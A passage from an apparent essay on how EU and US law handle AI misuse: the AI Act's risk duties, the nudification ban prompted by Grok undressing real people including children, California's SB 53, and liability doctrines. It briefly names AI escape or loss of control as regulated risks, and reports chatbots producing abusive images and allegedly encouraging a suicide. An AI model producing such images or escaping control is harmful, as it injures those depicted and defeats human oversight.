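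The final Act relies partly on the company using the system, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives an example of the trouble this might cause. If Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant and an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway, the employer may have changed Copilot's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. One lawyer in the article calls these rules a potential "massive time bomb". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, has since postponed the duties for recruitment and similar uses until December 2027, but the difficulty remains.

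The first draft of the EU AI Act did not include general-purpose models, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The member states' governments wanted to extend the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the models, and the final law largely took this approach.

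Most developers of general-purpose models must now document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever they advertise the models for. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

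The separate duties solve the problem of purpose, but they leave out much misuse. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An old chatbot could write the bereavement letter well, so the fraud probably isn't a systemic risk, no matter how many families lose money.

### A fixed list and a duty to search

The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers of the most advanced models to look for unlisted risks and also to assess four that the Code names. The process runs roughly as follows:

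1. List possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Sources include research, past incidents, similar models and warnings from the EU's AI Office.
2. Examine where each risk would come from and what it would be like, for example how fast it would spread and whether anyone could reverse the damage.
3. Decide which of these risks are systemic.
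4. Add the four fixed risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
5. Write scenarios for each risk, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.
6. Decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, add safeguards or restrict the model, then begin again.

The developer completes this process before release and keeps watching for new information afterwards. Testing must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

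This is a sensible approach when nobody can list every use, because the fixed list sets a minimum and the search can add to it. But the Code is stricter about the risks on the fixed list, for which a developer must define measurable levels of danger, mostly based on what the model can do. For a risk the developer finds itself, it may use another test of what is acceptable if such levels wouldn't suit. The search also relies on expert panels, incident records and the other methods developers already use, so it has the same blind spots. A developer that searched properly and missed a risk would probably still have followed the Code.

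Following the Code doesn't prove that a developer has obeyed the law. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although developers may rely on one that the Commission has judged adequate.

### Fake sexual images of real people

The Act's first bans began to apply in February 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). They covered practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, but not applications that "undress" people in photographs. The Act required companies to mark AI-generated pictures as artificial, but a label does little to help a woman whose face is on a naked body. For other protection, she had to rely on criminal, privacy and platform law.

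In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. A campaign group extrapolated this figure from a sample, so the true number could be quite different, but nobody disputes that there were many.

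The problem extends well beyond Grok. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. However, the search found manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait, which doesn't show that anyone had made a picture.

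The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 mainly to simplify the Act. Members of Parliament added a ban on these applications, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records, and it applied from 2 December 2026. The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate material of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. It combines intended purpose with foreseeable misuse:

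| What happens | How the ban applies |
|---|---|
| A website offers to undress anyone in a photograph | The provider breaks it, because this is the tool's purpose |
| A general image generator does so on request and has no safeguards | The provider breaks it, because the result is foreseeable and easy to repeat |
| A company finds a new way past a generator's good, up-to-date filter | The company breaks it, and the provider has to correct the weakness once it knows |
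| A designer's innocent request produces such a picture by accident | The designer doesn't break it |
| A boy makes a picture of a classmate at home | Criminal law may apply, but the Act's rules for deployers don't cover private use |

The second and third cases are the most useful for dealing with uses that nobody listed. A provider has to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse and respond to what it later learns, even if it didn't intend the misuse or predict its exact form. Its responsibility also depends on how it releases its system. If someone substantially retrains an open-weight model to undress people in images, the original developer may not be responsible for the resulting model.

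### Foreseen and left out

The Omnibus justifies the ban by "technological and societal developments" since legislators adopted the Act, but the misuse predates the Act. An app called DeepNude, which turned photographs of women into fake nudes, became notorious in June 2019. That October, the research company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it had found online were pornographic. The Commission published its proposal for the Act a year and a half later.

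The Code of Practice had also included nonconsensual intimate images in July 2025, among the examples that developers should consider when they list possible risks. Grok's developer, xAI, signed the chapter containing those examples. Under that chapter, however, developers then consider whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker models can undress people in photographs, so a developer could list the risk in the first step and drop it in the third.

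Legislators therefore seem to have foreseen the misuse and left it to other laws. That choice was defensible, since the blame falls most obviously on the person who makes the picture and the website that spreads it. Legislators were less prepared for a major social network to put the tool beside everyone's photographs. As with earlier predictions, the kind of misuse was easier to foresee than its form or scale.

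Vergnolle thinks existing law should have been enough, because the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. In its three annual reports, X never assessed Grok, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. If Vergnolle is right, a better list of misuses would have changed little, because this misuse was already listed and nobody acted on it. The argument is convincing for X, but less so for small undressing websites, because the strictest platform duties don't apply to them.

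The ban allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but it also needs enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but sites run from outside the EU will probably remain difficult to close.

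### Severe harms in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists severe harms instead of uses. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

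Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

California's definition of these harms has gaps. It considers each incident separately, so it would not cover criminals who used a model for 200,000 separate frauds of $5,000 each, even though the losses would total $1 billion. The definition might also exclude an attack on a hospital in which a hacker directed a model through each step, because a human was overseeing the model.

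New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also addressed misuse. It would have held a developer responsible for harm that someone else inflicted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

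Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. An auditor might also notice a risk that the framework omits, but only by thinking of a danger that the developer's staff had overlooked.

The EU defines a serious incident much more broadly. A single death or serious harm to one person's health counts, even if an AI system led to it only indirectly. The warfarin patient's stomach bleed could qualify, though it would fall far below the American thresholds.

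### Who should pay for unforeseen harm

None of these reports would repay the families who answered the bereavement letter. The families could try suing the chatbot's developer for negligence, but they would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen. Supporters like this rule because developers can avoid liability by being careful, and don't have to pay for harms that no careful company could have prevented.

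Courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the developer might be liable even if nobody could have foreseen letters to people named in death notices. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Disputes about unforeseen misuse may therefore depend largely on how broadly a judge describes the harm. A court that called the families' loss "fraud" would find it easy to foresee, but one that described the letters in detail might not.

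Negligence also requires a judgement about which precautions are reasonable. Under one well-known test, from a 1947 American case, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. When estimates are as uncertain as those in the voice fraud example, a developer that refused to pay for a precaution could be sensible or badly negligent, depending on whose estimate the court believed.

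A rule that bases liability on what a developer knew can discourage developers from looking for misuse, because a record of what they found may help somebody sue them. Courts can reduce this problem by also asking what the developer should have known, but outsiders often can't tell what a search would have revealed.

These claims can be hard to win. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that Walters had not shown negligence, because running a chatbot that could make mistakes was not enough to prove it.

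In November 2025 OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, partly by arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and used it in unforeseeable ways. His parents say the chatbot encouraged him. "Misuse" here has its wide legal sense, since nobody suggests he meant to harm others. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of planning or intending suicide. That estimate came after his death, but it would make it difficult to argue that such use was unforeseeable in cases about later deaths.

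Since January 2026, California has not let companies escape responsibility for harm by arguing that their AI caused it autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Strict liability would make the developer pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for this in 2024. He proposed that courts treat building and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they often treat blasting with explosives. The developer knows the most about the model and could buy insurance or raise its prices to cover the risk. Strict liability would also give it a reason to search for dangers that a court would not otherwise have blamed it for missing.

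A developer receives only part of the value that its model creates. Suppose that a model is worth $50 million a year to everyone, including $10 million in profit for its developer, and that misuse does $20 million of damage a year. People are $30 million better off overall. If strict liability makes the developer pay for all the damage, it loses $10 million a year and may withdraw the model, unless its customers will pay more. Strict liability is also a weaker deterrent to the worst disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay for them. Weil therefore suggests extra damages in smaller cases where something much worse could easily have happened.

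Courts may reach something between negligence and strict liability by treating chatbots as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with its characters. The judge accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

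The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused their harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. In most cases a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it might help the man on warfarin, but it wouldn't help the bereaved families, who lost only money.

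The remaining option is to hold the misuser responsible. This seems the fairest rule, because the fraudster chose to deceive people and the developer did not. It also lets a company sell a useful product without answering for every customer. The US Supreme Court relied on a related idea in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers. The Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided illegal gun sales, and that knowing some guns would reach criminals was not enough. It was applying a law that protects the gun industry, so the case is only a loose guide to AI.

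Misusers are often hard to hold liable because they are anonymous, abroad or penniless. Mladina's *EU prepovedala »aplikacije za slačenje«* (2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI over fake sexual images that users made of her with Grok, including one that showed her as the victim of a sexual assault. Pursuing each user separately would be slow, and another user could make a new image the next day, whereas xAI can change which requests Grok fulfils.

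Courts can also hold several parties responsible for the same harm. In some places, a victim may collect the full damages from one of them, which can then try to recover the others' shares. This helps victims most when the fraudster has disappeared, but a developer that was only slightly at fault could then have to pay the full amount.
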